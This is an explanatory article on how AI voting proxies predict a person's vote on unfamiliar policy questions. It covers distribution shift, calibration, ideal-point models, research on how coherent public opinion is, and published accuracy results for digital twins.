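# How AI voting proxies predict a person's view on a new policy question, and when they should ask

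## What is an AI voting proxy, and what does it have to predict?

An AI voting proxy is software that predicts how a particular person would vote on a policy question, then either advises that person or votes for them. It bases its predictions on the person's earlier votes, survey replies, interviews, or statements in their own words. Most current designs use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, so the proxy can process a ballot measure as printed. The usual argument for proxies is that modern societies produce far more decisions than anyone has time to study, but many of those decisions concern things the person has never given an opinion on.

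Suppose a voter named Ruth has answered 40 yes/no questions on taxes, housing, policing and schools. Her county now puts a measure on the ballot to pause the building of data centres, the large halls of computers behind internet and AI services. None of the 40 questions mentioned data centres. The proxy has to estimate the probability that Ruth would vote yes, using the 40 questions, her answers and the text of the new measure.

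Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, write the same task as a function that returns

P(y = 1 | x, p)

Here x stands for what the proxy knows about the person, p for the proposal, and y is 1 if the person approves and 0 if not. Fulay and colleagues describe two ways to get the number. The builder can include x and p in the prompt to a shared language model, then either ask for a confidence score or use the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. The builder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's own decisions. Fine-tuning may predict better, but Fulay and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned only on environmental and social proposals might fail on other subjects.

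Once it has a probability, the proxy can vote, advise or ask. At 0.97 it might vote yes on Ruth's behalf; at 0.55 it would do better to ask her. Whoever builds the proxy has to decide which probabilities lead to each action. The probability is a guess about Ruth's view, not about whether pausing data centres is a good idea.

### Estimating, advising and voting

The same prediction can serve quite different purposes, and how much a wrong guess matters depends on which one.

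Suppose a pollster estimates support for the pause by running a proxy for each of 10,000 residents, and 1,000 of the predictions are wrong. The total is still exactly right if 500 of the errors turn a yes into a no and 500 turn a no into a yes, but it is off by ten percentage points if all 1,000 are in the same direction. So a population estimate can be accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong, as long as the errors largely cancel out.

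That proviso may not hold. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone were more alike (an average similarity score of 0.745) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. The interview group had only 33 opinions, and similar wording doesn't prove that any agent misread its user, but these results suggest that proxies can lean the same way.

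When the proxy only advises, Ruth reads its suggestion and can reject it. Bad advice can still sway her, especially if she has thought little about data centres, but she has a chance to catch the mistake. When the proxy votes, a wrong guess becomes a wrong vote in her name, and she may never find out. An opposite mistake by a neighbour's proxy may cancel the error in the county's total, but Ruth's vote is still wrong. Voting for someone therefore requires accuracy about that individual, and a good record in polling is weak evidence that a proxy is fit to do it. Even accurate predictions wouldn't give the proxy authority to vote for her. Low and Duys acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that learning what someone would prefer falls well short of having a mandate to act for them.

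### From augmented democracy to working agents

César Hidalgo, in *Augmented Democracy*, dates the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018. Hidalgo, who directs a research centre on collective learning, had noticed that online direct democracy kept failing because too few people voted. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend tens of millions of euros, but few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. He concluded that people lacked time and attention, which better communication technology would not fix.

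His remedy was a "digital twin", a software model of an individual citizen that could either inform a decision or make it. The twin would predict how its user would vote on each bill before the national legislature. It would learn from questionnaires, from the user's corrections when it guessed wrong and, if the user agreed, from data such as reading habits and purchases. Users would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. Hidalgo wanted unofficial, non-binding experiments, and wrote that the technology of the time could not yet produce competent twins.

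Language models have since made the experiments much easier to run. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) applies Hidalgo's idea in an experiment on Brazilian volunteers' policy choices. Gudiño-Rosero argues that an agent can extend a citizen's participation only if it represents that citizen accurately enough.

Proxies that cast votes in public elections remain a proposal. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders first describe AI that gives advice, as simple websites already do after asking a few questions. They consider authorising a proxy to vote far more speculative, and suggest that it could check some of its guesses with its owner.

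The proposal for shareholders is more detailed. Mutual fund investors usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. Some managers now let investors choose from a menu of ready-made voting policies, but Fulay and colleagues note that only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Each policy also bundles preferences, so an investor who generally backs climate proposals but makes an exception for her own industry will find few that fit her.

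Under their scheme, an AI representative would learn from an investor's answers to multiple-choice and open-ended questions, asked at the start and from time to time afterwards. It would estimate her probability of approving each proposal, tell her how it voted and why, and take corrections. The fund would then weight each estimate by the investor's share of the money. Someone who holds 5% of the fund and has a predicted approval of 0.8 would add 0.04 to the total, or the full 0.05 if the fund rounds each prediction to a yes or no. The fund could split its votes in proportion to the result or cast them all with the majority. The scheme would both represent individuals and estimate the views of a population, so errors could cancel in the fund's total while particular investors remain misrepresented. It is still a plan, and Fulay and colleagues list pilots with asset managers as future work.

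Working voting proxies exist in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members use digital tokens to vote on spending and rules. Event Horizon, for example, built agents for members of several DAOs. Its *Agentic governance* describes a system in which users answer questions about their preferences and tolerance for risk, and can preview their agent's vote and step in. According to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*, all the agents share one language model and one library of documents, and differ only in a description of the user's personality and a list of things the user has asked the agent to remember. Each agent receives the new proposal, votes for, against or abstain, and writes out its reasons, by default even while the user is offline. Event Horizon then casts the whole pool's voting weight for the option that wins within the pool.

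Its history with one DAO, Arbitrum, shows that switching to AI agents can lead to a dispute over what members approved. In September 2024 Arbitrum lent the pool 7,000,000 of its ARB tokens for a year, to bring in members who lacked voting power. L2BEAT, a member organisation that had supported the loan, objected in 2025 that the switch to AI agents lay outside what the DAO had approved. The option of cutting the loan to 100,000 ARB came first in a members' vote, according to an update to *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

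Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, writes that Event Horizon peaked at more than 200 agents and that the initiative effectively ended when the loan ran out around September 2025. That date looks too early for the platform as a whole, because chvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] AGV*, posted a council election to Event Horizon's voting space, with voting from 27 November to 4 December. Shreves also mentions a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, for personal agents that vote based on an individual's preferences.

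Other working systems do something slightly different. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) says the UOMI Network has agents that vote for token holders by rules fixed in advance. As described, these agents have little to predict. The deliberation website Habermolt had 159 agents and 140 deliberations when Low and colleagues wrote their report. Its agents write opinions and rank proposed joint statements instead of casting ballots. When acting alone, they join a discussion only if they judge that their memory of the user is sufficient for it.

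The fact that a system runs is little evidence that it predicts well. Event Horizon's specifications explain how an agent votes, but they don't report how often its vote matches the one its user would have cast.

### Why 90% on old questions is not 90% on a new one

A builder would normally find such a figure for Ruth by hiding some of her answers from the proxy. The proxy learns from 30 of her 40 answers (the learning data) and predicts the other ten (the test data). If it gets nine right, it scores 90%, but ten questions make a small test. A proxy that is really right only 60% of the time would get nine or more right about once in twenty tries. Even if a much longer test of the same sort confirmed the 90%, Ruth could not apply that figure to the data-centre measure.

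The reason is that the builder drew the hidden questions at random from the 40. They cover taxes, housing, policing and schools, so each closely resembles some of the 30 questions that the proxy learned from, while the data-centre measure doesn't. Machine-learning researchers call such a question out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the ones the proxy learned from, so accuracy on the old ones may not carry over. A school levy that Ruth has never voted on is new but not out-of-distribution, because it closely resembles levies she has voted on. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models accurately predicted votes on unseen policy statements, but that accuracy doesn't show how much the unseen statements differed from the seen ones.

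A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where each a is the accuracy on one kind of question and each w is that kind's share of the test. Let the proxy score 95% on taxes and housing and 85% on policing and schools, with equal shares. The average is 90%. Data centres have a share of zero, so accuracy on them drops out of the sum, and the test would report 90% whether the proxy's accuracy on such measures was 95% or 40%. If a fifth of the next ballot concerned unfamiliar subjects and the proxy managed 55% on those, its overall accuracy would fall to 83%.

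The proxy also can't deduce the new answer from the old ones. Suppose Ruth said yes to every proposal that would have let builders put up more homes. She may dislike rules that stop construction, in which case she will probably vote no on the pause. Or she may just want cheaper rents, in which case her housing answers are almost no help in predicting her view on data centres, and a worry about electricity bills could lead her to vote yes. Both explanations fit all her housing answers and would predict a hidden housing answer equally well, but their predictions differ on the data-centre measure.

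Distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. For a voting proxy, it takes two forms. In covariate shift, the questions change but Ruth's way of answering them doesn't, as when data centres reach the ballot. In concept shift, the question stays the same but Ruth's answer changes. She might have opposed school levies for years and begun to support them once her own child started school. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes this danger for DAO agents, where circumstances change and the person either doesn't revise their preferences or doesn't tell the agent. A proxy could in principle recognise an unfamiliar question from its wording, but the wording of a school levy wouldn't show that Ruth has changed her mind.

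Both kinds of shift can also make the proxy's stated confidence unreliable. A proxy is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A proxy can be well calibrated without being accurate. If Ruth says yes to half of all questions, a proxy that always gives a 50% chance of yes is perfectly calibrated but useless to her. Calibration measured on her old answers, like accuracy measured on them, describes only how the proxy behaves on that mix of questions.

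The serious failure for a voting proxy is the confident error, a wrong guess made with enough confidence that the proxy votes without asking. Suppose the proxy votes alone whenever its confidence is at least 90% and asks Ruth otherwise. Over 100 measures, it votes alone on 60, with 95% confidence each time. If its confidence is well calibrated, about three of those votes will be wrong. If the measures are unfamiliar and only 75% of those guesses are right, about 15 will be wrong.

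## Why do past answers say anything about a new issue?

Ruth's answers on taxes and schools can help a proxy predict her vote on data centres only if people's opinions on different subjects tend to be related. If no combination of answers on the old subjects made support for the pause any more or less likely, a proxy with all 40 of her answers could do no better on the 41st question than guess how most people would vote. Political scientists have argued for sixty years about how closely people's opinions are related, which differs a great deal between politicians and everyone else.

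### What goes with what

The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), called this tendency constraint. He defined it as how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict the others. Someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension scheme, is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes federal aid to schools and nationalising industry. Constraint varies in degree, and a proxy needs a fair amount of it.

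Logic explains little of why a person's opinions on different issues go together. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget all at once, yet Converse noted that Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be the keenest on cutting taxes. Some of the connection comes from shared circumstances, since people in the same social position often have the same interests. Much of the rest comes from a few thinkers and politicians who assemble ideas into packages. Everyone else picks up "what goes with what", often without learning why. These packages also change over time. By the 1960s the American campaign against alcohol looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left.

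Later experiments on elites, as opposed to the mass public, fit this social explanation. Coppock and Green (2022) found that their elite sample lacked dynamic constraint, in which a change of mind on one issue forces changes on others, even though elites hold opinions that line up across issues. A further experiment suggested that their opinions may line up partly because other people are more likely to chide them for inconsistency. If that is right, a proxy that learns that Ruth has changed her mind on school levies has little reason to revise its guesses about her views on tax.

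A new issue may not belong to any package yet. If parties and commentators haven't settled which side favours a pause on data centres, Ruth has no convention to follow. A proxy that works out which side "ought" to favour the pause may then be predicting her view from a convention that doesn't exist.

Converse tested how far the public shared the politicians' packages by putting comparable questions to candidates for Congress in 1958 and to a sample of the electorate. He measured how closely the answers to each pair of questions went together, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The averages were:

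| Pair of questions | Candidates for Congress | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

For some pairs of issues, the associations differed much more between candidates and the public. Views on employment and on federal housing had an association of 0.59 among candidates and 0.08 among the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour an active role for the country abroad (0.35), but among the public the association was weakly negative (−0.17). Someone who used the candidates' pattern to predict ordinary voters' views on that pair would have done worse than someone who assumed no connection.

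These figures are old, and the American parties have since moved apart. Researchers still dispute how that has changed ordinary voters' thinking. In *Constrained Citizens?*, Hare (2021) calls the nature of ideology in the mass public "enigmatic" more than half a century after Converse wrote.

### Weak opinions or noisy questions?

Converse also had answers from the same people to the same questions at intervals of about two years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. He estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times. If people's answers to a question change at random, nothing else about them can predict those answers well, so instability puts an upper limit on constraint. Converse concluded that large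 parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

Other researchers blamed the questions. A single survey question measures opinion imprecisely, because people misread it or hesitate between two options and pick one. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) averaged each person's answers to many questions in the same broad area, such as government involvement in the economy. The averages showed well-structured and stable preferences. They became steadily more stable as the number of questions grew, and could approach the stability of party loyalty. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (Freeze and Montgomery, 2015) also argues that scholars have overstated how unstable and incoherent public opinion is.

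Averaging helps because it reduces the random noise in a person's answers. Suppose each answer is the sum of the person's stable view and random noise, and that the two have equal variance (the usual measure of spread). Two answers to the same question on different days will then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Averaging ten such answers cuts the noise variance to a tenth, so the correlation between two averages is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, even though the people and their views are the same in both cases.

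Converse had anticipated part of this objection. He found that respondents who had raised a particular controversy unprompted in their interviews gave much more stable answers on that subject, close to the level of party loyalty. The questions seemed to work well enough for people who cared about the subject, which suggests that noise in the questions can't be the whole explanation.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for a proxy than they were for the scholars. Averaging Ruth's 40 answers can give the proxy a much better estimate of her general outlook than any one answer could. But averaging also removes whatever is particular to each question, and her vote on a single ballot measure may depend on the particulars of that measure.

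### The ideal-point model

Political scientists turn constraint into predictions with the ideal-point model, which Poole and Rosenthal introduced in 1985 to analyse votes in Congress. It places every voter on a single line, usually read as running from left to right, and gives the probability of a yes vote as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bθ)))

The voter's position on the line is θ. Most people fall between −2 and 2, with the average at 0. The other two numbers describe the question, and Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, call them its popularity and its polarity. Popularity, written a here, is high when nearly everyone votes yes whatever their politics. Polarity, written b, measures how strongly the question divides people along the line. If b is positive, people with a higher θ are more likely to vote yes, and if b is negative, they are more likely to vote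 no.

If a is 2 and b is 0, everyone has an 88% chance of voting yes, so a proxy can predict Ruth's vote fairly well without any information about her. If a is 0 and b is 2, the chance depends entirely on her position. It is 88% at θ = 1, 50% at θ = 0, and 12% at θ = −1.

Legislators fit this scheme well. Gerrish and Blei report that the model correctly reproduced 98% of votes in the US House of Representatives in 2009–2010. But the model had already learned each bill's popularity and polarity from those same votes, and a proxy has no votes on a new ballot measure to learn from. Positions on different issues are also much more closely linked among members of Congress than among the public a proxy serves.

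Suppose that Ruth's 40 answers place her exactly at θ = 1, with no uncertainty at all, and that the data-centre measure has no general tilt, so a = 0. If b = 2, the formula gives

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

The proxy has no votes on data centres from which to learn b, however. People on Ruth's side of the line may support the pause because they want tighter rules on business. Or the support may come from the other side, from people who resent large outside companies buying up farmland, in which case b could be −2 and her probability of a yes would be 0.12. If the two cases are equally likely, the right answer is the average of the two:

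0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.50

A proxy that assumes b = 2 reports 88% where it should report 50%. If its builder lets it vote without asking whenever its estimate is above 85%, it will vote yes on Ruth's behalf, and it will be wrong half the time on measures like this one. A proxy can make this kind of confident error even when it has measured a voter's politics perfectly, because it has almost no information about the question.

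More questions on taxes and policing wouldn't fix this, because θ is already known. The proxy would be even more overconfident about a voter with stronger views. At θ = 2, the same assumption yields 98% confidence, while the right answer is still 50%. Evidence about b would help, and a proxy might get it from other voters' replies to the same measure. Even partial evidence is useful. If there is an 80% chance that b is 2 and a 20% chance that it is −2, Ruth's chance of voting yes is 73%, and a proxy with an 85% threshold would ask her.

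Using a single line also causes errors, even for legislators. The model got only 80.0% of the votes right for Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, and 83.3% for Baron Hill, an Indiana Democrat. Both men consistently departed from their party's usual position in particular policy areas. Paul, for instance, steadily opposed American military involvement abroad.

Gerrish and Blei therefore let each legislator's position shift by issue. Their program estimates from a bill's text how much of it concerns each issue, then shifts the legislator's θ by the sum of that legislator's adjustments for each issue, weighted by those proportions. On a measure honouring the national service programme AmeriCorps, the ordinary model got 31 of 408 votes wrong and the adjusted model got one wrong. The adjusted model also predicted votes withheld from it better than the ordinary model.

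Ruth might have a personal adjustment of −1.5 on housing and land use. If the text of the data-centre measure is 30% about land use and 70% about energy, her effective position becomes

1 + 0.3 × (−1.5) + 0.7 × 0 = 0.55

With a = 0 and b = 2, her chance of voting yes drops from 88% to 75%. The zero in that sum is unreliable because none of the 40 questions she answered concerned energy. The calculation treats her as having no special view on energy, but the proxy has no evidence either way, and she may, for example, be furious about her winter electricity bill.

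### Ideology, particular views and instability

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) measures how often ordinary people are like Ron Paul. It uses a survey by the political scientist David Broockman, who asked Americans 13 policy questions in early January 2014 and again in late February. The subjects included taxes, health care, immigration, abortion and gun control. The middle option for each question was the status quo, and the options on either side ranged from each party's typical position to more extreme ones. Of the 1,137 people in the first round, 513 also took part in the second.

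Lauderdale and colleagues treat each answer as the sum of three parts. Ideology is the part that follows from a person's position on a single line, as in the ideal-point model. Idiosyncrasy is a stable view on one issue that the person's views on other issues don't predict. Instability is whatever changes between the two rounds. Asking twice makes this split possible, because an odd answer given once could be a personal conviction or a slip.

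Averaged over the issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation between people's answers (95% interval 11% to 17%), idiosyncrasy for 42% (38% to 45%), and instability for 45% (41% to 48%); the shares total 101% because of rounding. Ideology therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the stable variation. Measurement error can explain part of the weak constraint that Converse found, but much of that weakness remains after removing the error. Converse had also considered whether less informed voters might hold personal combinations of beliefs that make sense to them, but rejected the idea because their answers were so unstable. Given the 42% share for idiosyncrasy, he seems to have been too quick to dismiss stable personal views, though such views needn't form a system.

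The averages combine issues that differ greatly. Answers about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, were the most ideological. Answers about immigration were the most idiosyncratic, with many people holding firm views that their other answers hardly predicted. Answers about trade unions were the most unstable.

Ideology explained 23% of the variation among respondents with above-average political knowledge and 12% among the rest, while instability accounted for 38% and 51%. Views on guns and unions were the best guide to other opinions for less knowledgeable respondents, but were among the worst guides for more knowledgeable ones. In the ideal-point model, this means the same question can have a different b for different kinds of voter. On the issues put to both state legislators and citizens, ideology explained 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among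 citizens.

Lauderdale and colleagues report shares of variation, which are not the same as rates of correct guesses. Their model assumes bell-shaped distributions, though, and for a yes/no question that splits the public evenly this allows a conversion. Someone who knows the part of people's views that makes up a share s of the variation, and nothing else, will guess the right side with a probability of

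1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

With s = 0.14, this comes to 62%, the expected score of a proxy that knows each voter's exact position on the main line and which way the question divides people. Adding a second line to the model raised the share for ideology to 24%, which would raise the score to about 66%. On questions with a lopsided majority, a proxy could score far higher, but mostly by guessing the majority's answer.

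These are rough figures, from 13 prominent issues in one country over a few weeks. A language model may also pick up finer patterns than two lines can capture, or use other facts about the person. But two of the study's caveats suggest that proxies may do worse than the figures imply. The people who returned for the second round were somewhat more knowledgeable than those who didn't, so the true share of ideology is probably lower. Lauderdale and colleagues also expect less prominent issues to show less ideology, less idiosyncrasy and more instability. A county measure on data centres is much less prominent than abortion or taxes.

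So Ruth's answers on taxes, housing, policing and schools can reveal the ideological part of her view on data centres, if the proxy also knows how the measure divides people. To learn a stable view she holds only about data centres, the proxy would need evidence closer to the subject, such as her answer on a similar measure or a remark in an interview about power lines near her home. Testing the proxy on a random selection of her old answers overstates how well it will do on a new issue, partly because her answers to questions on the same subject reflect some of the same specific views. No past answer can predict the part of her reply that would change if someone asked her again next month.

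### The retest ceiling

Because of that unstable part, even a very good proxy will get some answers wrong. Researchers estimate how many by asking the same people the same questions twice. The rate at which people repeat their own answers is called the retest ceiling, and it is the highest accuracy anyone can reasonably expect of a proxy. If Ruth repeats her answers 80% of the time, a proxy that matches her 76% of the time predicts her answers nearly as well as her own earlier answers do.

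Some researchers divide the AI's accuracy by people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes an experiment in which participants completed the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. AI agents predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio, so if participants repeated 80% of their answers, the agents would have predicted 68% of answers correctly (0.85 × 0.80), not 85%.

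The ceiling is a benchmark that a proxy can in principle beat. Suppose Ruth has a settled view on a yes/no question but, through haste or misreading, gives the opposite answer one time in ten. If she answers twice, her answers will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A proxy that always predicts her settled view will match any one answer 90% of the time, because only one answer is subject to error instead of two. In the survey that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, by the same conversion as before, people would land on the same side of an evenly split question about 69% of the time, while a predictor with perfect knowledge of their stable views would be right about 77% of the time. Reaching 77% would require knowing people's particular views as well as their ideology, and their answers on other issues don't reveal those particular views.

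A retest rate also depends on the questions, the people and the time between surveys. Most changes over two weeks are slips or hesitation, but over two years some are real changes of mind, and researchers can't separate the two with only two rounds of a survey. A proxy that matches the retest rate on abortion and taxes may therefore be limited to much lower accuracy on data centres, where, on Converse's account, many voters would be making up an answer on the spot.

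## How accurate are proxies on questions they have not seen?

Published accuracy figures for AI proxies range from about 50% to 85%, and much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. Some tests give the proxy two options, while others give it about five. Some researchers divide the score by the retest ceiling, the rate at which people give the same answer when asked again. The most important difference for Ruth is how much the test questions differed from the ones the proxy had learned from.

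New questions form a ladder of difficulty, which starts here with the easiest kind:

| What is new | Example for Ruth | What the proxy has to do without |
|---|---|---|
| A question on a familiar topic | A school levy, after she has voted on other levies | Her answer to that particular question |
| A whole topic | The data-centre measure | Her answers on anything closely related |
| The year | A school levy ten years after her last answer | Recent answers from her |
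| The issue itself | A measure on a technology newer than the proxy | Anyone's answers, and any text about who takes which side |

The data-centre measure is a new topic for Ruth's proxy, and may be nearly a new issue too. If her county only began arguing about data centres last year, the language model may have been trained on very little text about who wants a pause there and why.

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) distinguishes three prediction tasks. In missing data imputation, one person's answer is missing but other people answered the same question. In retrodiction, the question appeared in a survey in some years but not others. In unasked opinion prediction, the training data contain no answers to the question. A proxy facing a new ballot measure has to do unasked opinion prediction, unless it can first see how some other voters answered.

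The ideal-point model learns its two numbers for each question from other people's answers to it. More elaborate predictors learn a longer list of numbers, called a vector, for each person and each question. They can't learn a vector for a question nobody has answered, so a language model has to estimate from the wording alone how the question will divide people.

### Familiar questions, new people

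An early test of Hidalgo's augmented democracy used the same questions with different people. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices over 67 proposals, or about 33 choices each. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used these choices to fine-tune six language models in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*.

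Gudiño and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves. For each choice made by someone in the first half, they wrote a prompt giving the person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, followed by the two proposals. They then fine-tuned each model to name the proposal the person had picked. They used LoRA, a method that adjusts only a fraction of a model's parameters (about 12% here) and so takes much less computation. Finally, they had the models predict the second half's choices from the same kind of description.

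LLaMA-2 got 76.7% of the choices right. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon each got between 69% and 71%. Random guessing would get 50%, and BERT, an older and much smaller model, did barely better.

Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose a proposal of Lula's over one that was not in his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every language model was right at least 80% of the time. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 such comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule can't make a prediction, but the models were right between 65% and 77% of the time.

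This is reasonable evidence that the models had learned more than party lines, but weaker evidence that they had learned anything about individuals. A model could do well on two proposals from the same programme by learning which of the 67 proposals were popular among the first half of the participants.

Gudiño-Rosero's thesis repeats the experiment with the same six models and describes it as predicting views on proposals that participants had not previously evaluated. The models' training data included no choices by the people they were tested on, but it did include many other people's choices among the same 67 proposals. Ruth's proxy, by contrast, has information about her but none about the new question.

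Gudiño and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 some of each person's own choices and had it predict the rest, including choices involving new proposals. They scored these predictions only in aggregate, by how well they helped to recover each proposal's overall popularity. On that measure, a person's own choices helped more than demographic details did. That is encouraging for proxies that learn from past answers, but a popularity score can be high even when many individual predictions are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. For example, a random 5% of the participants (about 13 people) accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity. Adding one model's demographic predictions for other people raised this to about 75%, even though the models were wrong about individual choices roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

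All six models that Gudiño and colleagues tested were more accurate for liberal participants than for conservatives or centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education. Some predictions also depended on which proposal came first in the prompt, and in some cases a model kept the same prediction less than 70% of the time when the order changed. The team concluded that language models were not ready for full use in augmented democracy. The models tested are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are out of date.

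### New questions on familiar topics

The Stanford experiment described earlier, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues published in 2024, gave its proxies far more information about each person. Its agents learned from interviews with about 1,000 people and scored 85% of the retest rate. The agents had not seen the survey questions, though a long interview can easily cover the same subjects. Fulay and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that richer personal context makes language models more accurate about individuals and less biased.

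Later work has been less encouraging. Much of it uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset published in 2025 by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, which contains answers from 2,058 people to more than 500 questions on personality, values, politics, money and other topics. The dataset reserves 88 questions from 17 tasks for testing "digital twins", models that try to answer as a particular person would. Peng and colleagues (2025) then ran a large test of such twins. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) reports that the test found systematic distortions and only weak correlations between people and their twins. This suggests that more personal data won't solve the problem by itself.

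Deng and colleagues looked for a better way to use the data. They worked with the dataset's shopping questions, which show a product and its price, such as a 30-pack of Capri Sun juice for $9.43, and ask whether the person would buy it. Given a person's entire survey history, the small language model GPT-5.4 nano predicted 57.3% of the answers correctly in one survey wave and 55.8% in the next.

They then had a program search the history for the parts that helped predict purchases. It proposed traits that might affect purchases, found each person's answers relating to those traits, and kept a trait only if adding it improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. It kept two traits, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, which were measured by seven survey questions. The program also wrote a rule for when each trait should count. Given the seven answers and the rule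 instead of the full history, the same model got 62.3% and 62.6% right for 30 new people and 20 new products. Three other models given the full history, including the larger GPT-5.4, were not detectably more accurate.

This test used new questions within one familiar task, and it concerned shopping, not politics. Even so, it suggests that choosing the relevant past answers can help more than adding more answers or using a bigger model. Deng and colleagues found the relevant traits by checking them against real purchase decisions on similar products. Ruth's proxy can't check which of her 40 answers matter in this way if it has no answers about data centres, from her or anybody else.

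Rewriting a survey history as a structured profile helps less when the test covers more kinds of question. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) turned the histories of 100 people into three-part profiles covering their background, how they make decisions and what they value. Across 17 held-out tasks, the profiles beat the raw histories by only 1.27 percentage points with one model and 1.19 with another. Most of the gain came from the part on what people value. Letting the program draw bolder inferences about each person gave no detectable improvement. Shopping questions made up a third of the test items and accounted for much of the gain. With the tasks weighted equally, the advantage remained statistically significant for only one of the two models.

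The closest test to Ruth's case is *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, from Renmin University in Beijing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 92 long-term residents of one urban community for about two hours each. Residents told their life stories and answered up to 50 questions on nine local subjects, such as how to share the cost of installing lifts, where people should park, and how well the property managers do their job. These questions are much closer to a county ballot measure than to the national issues that most surveys cover.

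For the test, Chen and colleagues kept the 60 residents whose answers were the most complete and unambiguous. They hid some of each resident's answers and had 18 language models predict them from the resident's life story, up to ten of the resident's other answers, or both. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the resident's choice exactly. With both the life story and other answers, the best model, GLM-5, got 49.7% right, and GPT-5 got 47.7%.

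Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a much smaller model on the residents' data. They gave it each life story with a random selection of the resident's other answers, starting with a few and adding more as training went on, so that it would learn how one answer relates to another. It reached 51.6%, at about a sixteenth of GLM-5's cost.

Many of the questions had several options, so a score of 50% is better here than it would be on yes/no questions. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues put chance at about 21%. Life stories alone raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average across the 18 models. To check that the gain didn't come merely from a longer prompt, the researchers gave one model a jumble of text from other residents, matched for length, and tried to infer the resident's answer from the model's internal activity. The jumbled text was hardly more useful than no text, and the resident's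 own life story did better than it by up to 7 points.

But adding personal information soon stopped helping much. The first two of a resident's other answers improved accuracy the most, and going from eight to ten added only about one point. The models were still wrong about half the time, even though the subjects were local and familiar and the residents were chosen because their answers were clear. Some questions asked about facts, such as whether the resident's building had a lift. If Ruth's proxy follows the same pattern, her answers to another 40 questions on taxes and schools may do little for its accuracy, even on those subjects.

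Models do better at predicting how a whole population divides. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on US opinion surveys and compared its predicted distribution of answers with the public's using Wasserstein distance. This measures how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the real one, so zero is a perfect match. On randomly chosen questions left out of training, fine-tuning reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.13, almost as low as the 0.12 on the training questions.

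Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, trained models on part of the World Values Survey, then tested them without further adjustment on new questions, new populations, and both together. Their best method, applied to the model Qwen3-32B, was off by 0.051 on new questions, 0.062 on new populations and 0.069 on both. The untrained model was off by 0.088, 0.105 and 0.101, respectively.

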